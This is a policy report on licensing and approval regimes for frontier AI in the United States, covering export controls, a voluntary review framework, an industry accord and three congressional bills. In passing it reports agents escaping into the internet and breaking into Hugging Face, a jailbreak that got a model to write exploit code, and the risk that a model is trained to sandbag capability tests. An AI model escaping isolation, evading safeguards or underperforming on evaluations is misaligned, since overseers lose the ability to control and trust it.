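Most of this research covers jobs that pay far less than frontier AI development, and the cost of an examination would deter few people from entering such a well-paid field. A compulsory degree could do more damage by excluding talented self-taught engineers. The midwifery result is a reason to expect licences to improve quality only if AI engineers, like midwives, have reliable methods to learn.

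### Standards, secrecy and code written by AI

Around 2000, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed licences for software engineers because it thought the field lacked the necessary body of knowledge. Sharma notes that the legal scholar Bryan Choi has similar doubts about holding AI engineers to a professional standard. She replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and that creating a profession would force engineers to develop better standards.

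Her answer is convincing for many ordinary AI products. She cites a review of 62 models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course, which found none of them fit for clinical use. Many had basic errors that a trained engineer should have avoided. But frontier developers don't yet know how to make a model reliably stay within its limits. Malpractice law could even protect poor methods, since an engineer who tested a model as badly as everyone else would have followed accepted practice.

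Secrecy would make it hard to judge individual engineers. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most experts who understood a disputed decision would work for the defendant's employer or a competitor. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose valuable shares in the company if they criticised it. Sharma wants engineers to share safety information the way doctors share new treatments, but Congress would probably have to override the engineers' confidentiality agreements.

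An AI company could also avoid a licensing requirement by moving its training team to another country or having engineers there do the work remotely. This isn't possible with reactor operators, who have to work at the plant. The US government could require licences for everyone who works on a model sold in the United States, but it would then have to examine engineers abroad and investigate complaints against them.

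AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, which further weakens the case for licensing engineers. An engineer can carefully check a colleague's program and take responsibility for it, but nobody can check everything that thousands of AI agents produce. Nuclear regulators have already relaxed personal licensing where safety depends less on a plant's operators. A new US framework for reactors took effect in April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Under the rule *Generally licensed reactor operators* (eCFR), anyone employed at the controls of certain plants has a licence automatically, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend it. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that this applies only to plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action. AI developers have handed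 much of their work to AI systems without any comparable demonstration of safety.

### Licensing executives and safety officers

A government could instead license the few people who decide whether to train, test or release a model. It could follow the British example and require each developer to name one person responsible for isolating tests, another for protecting the model's weights and another for approving releases. Each would need the regulator's approval in advance.

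This would avoid some of the difficulties with licensing engineers. An executive would be accountable for the decision to use a system, whoever or whatever had written the code, as Abarca was at TSB. The regulator also wouldn't need to settle how to build a safe model before asking whether the executive had taken reasonable steps. After the Hugging Face incident, a named executive at OpenAI would have had to explain why the company had not acted on its early warnings.

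Moving engineers abroad would also matter less. Forvis Mazars describes a British role for the person with overall responsibility for activities that another company in the group carries out for a UK firm. A similar rule could cover an executive at a foreign parent company, though it might be difficult to collect a fine from someone abroad.

A safety officer with the power to block a release would have more influence than an ordinary engineer who objected. The company could still dismiss the officer, so the regulator would need to question both the dismissed officer and the proposed successor. Otherwise the company could keep looking until it found someone willing to approve the release.

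Chief executives might be harder to remove. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A regulator that tried to ban a popular chief executive could face similar pressure. Fines as small as Abarca's would also do little to deter people who earn millions of dollars a year.

Secrecy would remain a problem unless the regulator could inspect the company's records and question its staff. British financial regulators can do this because they already license and supervise financial firms. An AI regulator would need similar powers over developers before it could judge whether an executive had taken reasonable steps.

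## How the US government came to approve model releases in 2026

The agencies that license reactors, medicines and banks act under statutes that define their powers, but no US statute requires permission to release an AI model. In the summer of 2026 the federal government still kept most customers from using the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models for roughly two weeks each, first by order and then by request.

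The sequence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations. They used the model to repair software in a programme called Project Glasswing. By June it had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

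Until then the Trump administration had opposed this kind of oversight. On its first day in office it had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers give the government their safety tests. After Mythos it considered a formal licensing system, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes as a "brief flirtation". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the president was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

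### The order of 2 June

The order that Trump eventually signed, Executive Order 14409, deals only with hacking. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The definition does not include biological misuse or loss of control.

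The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered, and if so give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

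Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

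### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

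The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. By his account, the export control was a last resort. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company added that recalling models for such a flaw would "essentially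 halt" new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the shutdown did little to keep such code from attackers. These are the company's own tests, but the government has published none that contradict them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the department, was responsible for that evaluation. But Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

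The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 had "appropriate safeguards" for use by certain trusted partners. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that his letter dropped the licence requirement for named organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that a second letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic still coordinated with the government over which further partners could have Mythos, although it no longer needed a licence.

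Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised to give the government a share of its computing power, staff to help with the testing, and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That standard is too vague for another developer to follow.

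### How an export rule reached American customers

An export control could cut off even customers inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for sensitive exports. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

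Under a separate "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The June letter combined the two rules, so Anthropic needed a licence before a German could use Fable, whether in Berlin or in Boston. A service with hundreds of millions of users and no check on nationality can exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that businesses that had built Fable into their own software could lose service even if their American staff raised no export issue.

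The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but not its weights or code. The department had said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation it cited was about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

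The department could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill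 in January 2026 to extend them to it.

A company that receives an "is informed" letter has few ways to challenge it. It can apply for a licence, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy then review the application. Kessler testified that the letter itself did not need this review. The company can also appeal within the Commerce Department. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which judges normally review federal agencies, so in court the company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

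Anthropic did not sue over the June letter. But one of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to annul the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records, so no court ruled on the order. A control that lasts 18 days can easily end before a judge considers it, and the government remains free to impose another.

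### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request the US government had made to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

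The preview opened to about 20 companies on 26 June. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* called this a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others.

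CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Mills that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted." But *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said the company had changed many things while negotiating with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman did not specify the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether they made the model safer.

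The White House was right that OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 in June. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models, so a company that received a request had good reason to treat it as an instruction. Kessler later made the connection himself, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the process in the June order.

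The review also did nothing about OpenAI's internal testing, which led to the Hugging Face break-in the same month.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but it declined to publish the document. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

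Mills obtained an outline of the framework from people who had attended briefings. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and they asked for models as close as possible to public release.

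Limiting employees' access restrains internal deployment only during the review, and developers would not submit early research models like those involved in OpenAI's incidents. Excluding open models leaves a larger gap, because a review before publication is the government's only chance to prevent harm from them.

The White House's decision not to publish the framework has drawn complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that companies that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to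 join without knowing the terms.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy argues that the design pushes companies to take part. The test is classified, so a developer has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the early customers, which gives companies that take part a commercial advantage. Reddy considers whether a developer could decline and bet that the government would do nothing. Few would take that risk after what happened to Anthropic in June.

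### The September accord and its deadlines

After the summer's break-ins, the administration turned to what companies do internally. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, and the accord is not limited to AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks.

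*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

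The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

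The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates and no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly at Enron and in factories in Gujarat. Still, the accord covers models during training, which the August framework mostly doesn't, and because its deadlines are public, outsiders can see which companies miss them.

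### Favouritism, delay and the case for emergency powers

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against it. The Democratic-leaning think tank fears that a president could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. An administration could also name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. These examples are hypothetical, but such abuses would be hard to detect without published criteria or disclosure.

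The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry more concrete. Early in 2026 it labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export controls. On 22 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released a hacking model that rivalled Mythos and met far less resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

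The government also restricted OpenAI's next model within days, which weakens the case that the export controls on Anthropic were retaliation. OpenAI received a request rather than a ban, but if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already turned down a request before it was banned. The public evidence does not prove retaliation. The government could have resolved much of the doubt by publishing its tests and reasons. Four House members from both parties asked for them in June. Their letter, in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, also asked what standards would apply to other models.

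Some critics reject vetting even under clear rules. In May, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons 2026, American Enterprise Institute) argued that compulsory review would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praised the June order for rejecting licences but criticised the government's role in choosing trusted partners. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with physical goods to track.

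The June shutdown supports these critics' argument about the downsides, since it took a tool away from people defending computer systems as well as from possible attackers. The summer's break-ins only slightly weaken their claim that there is little security to gain, since a review before release would not have prevented them.

Others hold that the government needed some power to act quickly. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Just Security observes that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no way to act except by private letter. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

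An emergency power is easiest to justify when a danger appears suddenly and officials have hours to respond. It is much harder to justify for routine releases such as GPT-5.6, which the government can see coming for months. Officials could have written down their criteria before that model was ready. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Several members of Congress disagree and have proposed bills that would write the government's power over releases into law.

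## Three US bills that would let government approve or block models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three detailed bills that would give the federal government the power to keep a frontier model off the market. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the House on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a statement carried by the same service. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July.

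According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and what happens if the government doesn't act.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Schiff | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy |
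| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Rule for release | Only with approval | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act would set up a system of prior approval, like the one for medicines, so a slow regulator would delay models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could go ahead while the regulator is still deciding, so a shortage of staff would weaken oversight rather than cause delays.

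Congress has passed none of these bills. Any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but President Trump could still veto a bill. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what his administration already does, though Trump has avoided calling it licensing.

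### The FRONTIER Act of July

The July bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's part on frontier models into a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The revised bill may differ on any of the details below, but they show the choices lawmakers have to make when writing a law of this kind.

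The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The duties then depend on the company's size.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duty |
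|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above, plus assessment by an independent verification organisation |

A company has to exceed both figures to enter a tier. One that spent $10 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would therefore fall into no tier, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could respond if ordinary models started to exceed them, but not if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

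The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Very large developers would have to reduce such risks until the model's expected benefits outweighed them.

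Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. With a 3% chance, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The test also adds up everyone's gains and losses, so large benefits to customers could justify a serious danger to people who never use the model.

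An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by the government, that audits developers against set requirements. Under the July bill, an applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. An organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. It would have a defence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

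This gives the verifier something to lose from a lenient report, which credit rating agencies largely lacked before 2008. But a catastrophe may be so rare that a careless verifier keeps its licence for years. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" because technology changes faster than any law, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

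Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That is about a fifth of daily revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion a year. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could enforce the penalties. The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk.

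The revision keeps the verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the earlier version, is not formally on the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### One model, from training to release

A developer might train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, then run a thousand copies as agents for three months, mostly to write code and design experiments for the next model. After that, it would put the first model on sale.

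During training, the MONITOR Act would not yet require approval, and the revised FRONTIER Act would impose no federal safety standard. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be working inside the company, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also have limited how much more capable the new model may be than its predecessors.

The SAFE AI Act would require the government to test the model before the engineers start using it. The MONITOR Act would still not require approval. The July FRONTIER Act falls between the two. Nobody outside the company would have to agree before the thousand agents started work, but large developers would have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. An auditor would check that the company had followed its framework, and for the largest developers a verification organisation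 would judge whether the framework was good enough.

The MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would require the model to pass another round of government testing and meet the government's standards before release, and the Commerce Secretary could still block it. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the company release the model unless the government intervened.

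If one of the agents, once on sale, broke into a hospital's computers while doing a harmless task for a customer, the SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable to the hospital, because the action was unintended and the hospital was a third party. The act would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The liability rule would cover harm that the tests had missed. It would work somewhat like a Pigouvian tax, but only up to what the company can afford to pay.

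### Models that never leave the company

An approval rule that applies at release does not prevent harm from unreleased models, which the Hugging Face break-in showed is possible. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build a more capable one. In the example above, the successor may be half finished by the time the regulator examines the first model.

Requiring approval at release could even make this problem worse. If a company needs permission to sell a model but not to use it internally, it has a reason to keep its best models to itself and sell what they produce, such as software or drug designs.

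In September 2026 a group of organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sent the Senate a letter asking for models to be examined more before they are used "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them. Such monitors could report a dangerous internal use, but stopping it would depend on the government's power to block models before release.

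The SAFE AI Act comes closest to closing the gap, but testing before internal deployment can come too late. Modern training includes letting a model act and rewarding it for good results, so a model can do damage before there is a finished version to test. The OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May and June 2026, for example, ran on models still in training. To address this risk, the evaluators would also have to check how well the company isolates its training runs.

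### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first US bill to directly address the speed of development, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors.

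Under a limit on capabilities, CAISI might measure the length of the programming tasks that a company's best model can reliably finish, and let that length double at most every six months. If the best model manages 40-hour tasks in January, the company would be allowed one that manages 80-hour tasks in July. Developers can't predict a model's abilities precisely, so the company would have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop when it reached the limit. The company might also be tempted to train a model to do badly on the test.

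Limits on inputs are easier to check in advance. For example, CAISI could allow each new model up to three times the training compute of the last one. But if researchers find algorithms that achieve twice as much with each operation, the new model will be as capable as one trained with the old algorithms on six times the last model's compute. Automated research could speed up such discoveries, so a limit on compute would probably need the rule on human oversight as well.

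That rule would be difficult to write, because an engineer could approve hundreds of AI-written changes an hour without reading them, which is not meaningful oversight. CAISI could instead reserve certain decisions for people, such as starting a large training run or changing what a model is trained to do, and have its evaluators check the records.

Some people in the industry support such limits. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would bind only developers within reach of US law, and foreign rivals could use the time to catch up. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would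 direct CAISI to track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves. CAISI would need that information to set sensible limits.

### Do licences protect the companies that already have them?

Critics of licensing argue that large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more business. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes up 2% of a developer's budget of $1 billion but 0.2% of a budget of $10 billion. Delay also hurts small companies more, because a start-up with a single model earns nothing while it waits for approval. Established companies may also gain influence over the tests, since they employ most of the people who understand them.

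The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act replied that they had tied its duties to heavy spending on AI development so that "smaller innovators" could avoid unnecessary red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. This addresses the concern for ordinary start-ups, which spend far less than $1 billion. It does less for a company trying to become the sixth or seventh frontier developer, which would face the full set of duties just as it became a serious competitor. A regulator could reduce that burden with lower fees and faster reviews for newcomers, much as the Food and Drug Administration can waive a small company's first application fee.

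Developers' lobbying is mixed evidence on whether licences would benefit the leading companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. Critics suspected it of wanting to keep competitors out. If licences were such an advantage, the leading companies should be asking for them now, but Anthropic's recent draft bill would narrow the government's power to block models. The companies may have concluded that a light federal law would suit them even better.

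NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warned that aggressive audits and compulsory data sharing under the June draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text would require the regulator to set up a secure way of submitting reports and to protect trade secrets. That would reduce the risk, but any verifier with access to several developers would still be an attractive target for spies.

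### Open-weight models

Approval laws would most burden developers that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a regulator would have reason to be much stricter before publication. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule also raises the question of whether a developer should be liable for what a model does after a stranger has retrained it.

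Supporters of open models say that strict rules would deprive universities and small companies of tools they can study and adapt. They also say the rules would do little for safety while Chinese developers continue to publish their models. In the dispute over Fable, for example, Anthropic found that a Chinese model could produce the same exploit code.

The July FRONTIER Act contained a partial answer. Its compute threshold would exempt smaller open models. It also excluded harm from information that was already public in a similar form, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. But it treated the release of weights as a change that could call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is reasonable because publishing the weights removes safeguards that depend on the developer's servers. A US law can keep American developers from publishing models more dangerous than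 those already online, even though it can't remove foreign models from the internet.

### Too few testers and an 18-month wait

CAISI receives $15 million a year, and the June draft would have authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. If each tester costs $300,000 a year, $15 million pays for 50 testers, or about six for each of eight developers, with no money left for computing. With $100 million, each developer would get about 40. Even $100 million is only about a tenth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and Congress would have to approve the money separately each year unless developers paid fees.

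Private verifiers could do some of the work, but most of that industry does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This favours the SAFE AI Act's design, provided that CAISI can compete with the developers for staff.

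Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028. The leading developers release new flagship models every few months, so the first models tested under the act could be several generations ahead of those its drafters had in mind. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines, with rules due in 180 days and published frameworks within a year.

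A regulator needs time to hire staff, consult the public and write standards that can survive a lawsuit. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Jacobs describes these as a power for "serious and immediate danger", which would fit a model already breaking into power stations better than one that might do so next year. Until the standards were ready, the Secretary would also decide without published criteria, as in June 2026. Congress could start some duties at once, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, which don't depend on an agreed safety standard.

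### Challenges in court

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because it lacked safeguards. The Court said that a censor had to decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban, and that the judge had to rule promptly. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech and that an approval law for models needs the same protections.

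Courts have considered a similar claim about computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The claim may be weaker for model weights than for the code in either case, since nobody can read a message in them.

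The government's position would therefore be strongest when it blocked a model for what the model could do, such as hacking a server by itself, and weaker when it objected to information or opinions in the model's answers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale or closure of TikTok in the United States, mainly because of the data China might collect, not because of the videos. Limits on training or on unsupervised research would also be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because they regulate how a company works.

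Companies could also bring challenges under administrative law, which governs what agencies may do. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Terms such as "meaningful human oversight" would invite lawsuits unless Congress defined them or clearly left the details to the regulator. Courts also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. The three bills would supply that permission, which makes them easier to defend in court than the old export rules that the Commerce Department stretched to cover Fable.

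Opponents may object to giving private verifiers a say in who can sell a product. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to rely on a private company's calculations because the agency made the final decision. A verification organisation that advises the Commerce Department would fit that pattern, but one with its own veto might not.

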